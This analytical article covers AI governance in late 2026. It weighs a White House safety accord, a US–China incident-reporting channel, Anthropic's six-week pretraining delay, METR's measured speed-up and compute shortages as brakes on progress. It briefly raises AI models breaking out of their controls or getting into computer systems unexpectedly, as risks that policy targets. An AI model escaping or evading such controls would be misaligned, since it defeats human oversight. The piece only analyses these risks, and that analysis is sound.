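On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its terms had little to do with slowing AI progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

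On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying out parts of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these:

- By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
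- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But the last deadline is four months after the signing, long enough for models' time horizons to double at the recent rate. A company could also meet every deadline while training models as fast as before.

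After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced an agreement with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Neither limits what either country builds. Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation, but still listed coordination with China as future work.

The channel could still make later limits easier to negotiate. A government that had considered the danger too small to justify holding back might change its mind if the other side reported that an AI had escaped its controls. The channel would help only if each government reported incidents that embarrassed its own companies.

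Trump rejected slowing AI down. He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker, and at the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI. This fits the view that the United States has the tools to restrain AI but is unwilling to use them. Trump's opposition also limits what companies can do together, since they may need his administration's help with antitrust law.

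Congress has not filled the gap. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also supports tighter controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers without requiring China's consent. Combining the two could reduce the disadvantage to the US of restraining its own developers, though the Chinese government might see it as an attempt to win the race rather than to slow it.

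### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leads in AI are short. WPXI reports that he thinks only a few months usually separate the top American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. By those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models. The delay was a serious commercial concession, but it was short relative to the pace of progress. The table shows what fraction of a doubling in time horizons occurs during delays of different lengths.

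| Delay | Horizons double every 196 days | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Six weeks | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 60 to 90 days | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.49 to 0.74 | 0.67 to 1.0 |
| One year | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. If all of Anthropic's later models are also six weeks late, its best model will have a time horizon of 79 hours on the day it would otherwise have reached 100. This is an upper estimate of the delay's effect on one company, because smaller-scale research continues and engineers may make up time later.

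If Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as METR's findings suggest, it gained about 47 extra weeks of progress at the old pace in a year. Six weeks at the new pace equals about 11 at the old one, so the six-week delay cancels roughly a quarter of that gain.

The delay is also far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for to work on alignment. Anthropic would need about nine such delays to gain one year and 17 to gain two, and the whole frontier would slow by that much only if Anthropic's rivals did the same.

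A single delay moves the trend line to the right without changing its slope. A waiting period for every generation of models could also reduce the slope. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and can't begin the next until the latest model is allowed to help. A 14-day wait would reduce progress from three generations a year to 2.7, and a 60- to 90-day wait would reduce it to about two. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

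Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart. If each had been enough of an advance to fall under a 60- to 90-day rule, it would often still have been waiting when the next one was finished. Companies could then overlap their projects, so that each new model helped with the one after next. Their computers would stay busy, but the feedback loop would be longer. The rule would also give people two or three months to study a model before it influenced other models, which could be worth more than the slowdown itself.

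### Whether progress slowed after September

The public record shows no sign of a slowdown. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring above the earlier trend. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out for a restricted group on the same day as Fable 5.2. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month of the year.

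But new releases are poor evidence about recent decisions, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before releasing it. The pretraining that Anthropic moved to January won't affect its released models until sometime in 2027. The pauses in August and September may also have delayed models that nobody outside the companies knows about.

METR's study comes closer to measuring development as it happened. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that included the first pauses and Amodei's first essay. They still found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ETV Bharat points out that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down at the time.

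Even METR's data couldn't reveal a pause of a few weeks. Losing six weeks in a year would reduce the average rate of progress by about 12 per cent, while METR's 95 per cent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Across METR's alternative methods, the estimate varies even more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tailored to benchmarks than other companies' models.

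The data therefore rule out a dramatic slowdown but can't show whether the pauses had their intended effect. To find out, an evaluator would need the companies' internal schedules, a record of how they used their compute during each pause, and the dates when delayed work restarted. Companies could give embedded evaluators all of these without publishing them.

### Shortages as unplanned brakes

Shortages of chips, memory or electricity could slow AI without anyone agreeing to it. A worldwide shortage would also avoid some of the problems of a voluntary pause, because it would affect rivals at the same time and no company would have to trust another.

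A modest shortage could matter more than Anthropic's six-week delay. The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a shortage cut that growth to twofold, quarterly additions would be three months behind the earlier trend after a year. That lag is twice as long as Anthropic's delay and would affect the whole industry.

There is little sign that scarce compute slowed AI progress in 2026. The growth in added capacity had not slowed by November, and METR tentatively saw no serious obstacle ahead at Anthropic. Neither finding rules out local delays. A company can have chips it can't use because a data centre is waiting for power, and it may run fewer experiments than its researchers would like even while total capacity keeps growing. Scarce compute probably holds progress below the rate that unlimited chips would allow, but it has done so for years,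 so the trend already reflects it.

A shortage is also a poor substitute for a policy. Nobody can time it to coincide with the arrival of a dangerous model, and companies would be under pressure to use the chips they had for products and faster models rather than safety research. The shortage could end quickly once new factories or power stations opened. Governments that wanted to slow AI by limiting supply would have to control supply deliberately, for example through an agreement on chips.

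### Evidence of restraint, or of its limits

The pauses disprove the strongest version of premise 3. Two leading companies held back work on frontier models while competing with each other, without a law or treaty requiring it, and OpenAI says that doing so hurt its competitive position. Investors didn't necessarily punish restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei described the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, although the rise can't be attributed to the delay because his essay contained other news. Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

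A more sceptical reading is that the companies did what suited them. Protecting model weights from theft also protects trade secrets, and a company that releases a dangerous product risks lawsuits and investigations. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in late October, and said the purpose was to protect its weights. Companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors, so the prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay was real. It also gives some support to the stated reason, since better protection against theft was part of Amodei's explanation. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

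Others suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden its competitors, as the White House adviser David Sacks alleged in 2025. UA.News cites a reply by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas people are discussing AI rules openly and already distrust the industry. His point makes a conspiracy less likely, but a company can argue for a rule in public and still benefit from it. Amodei's waiting period would also apply to Anthropic, and would hurt it most if it were ahead.

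A few weeks spent fixing security flaws can prevent a theft, whether the company paused out of conscience or fear of its shareholders. Motives matter more for predicting what companies will do when safety and profit conflict more sharply. So far they have chosen short pauses whose length they controlled, during a period of unusually fast progress, and none has given up its position at the frontier.

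Anthropic has promised to delay pretraining again in January if its safety and security work isn't good enough, but the company will judge that itself. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the original delay, because rivals would have had another six weeks to catch up. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need to know what standard Anthropic set and how its internal evaluators judged the result.
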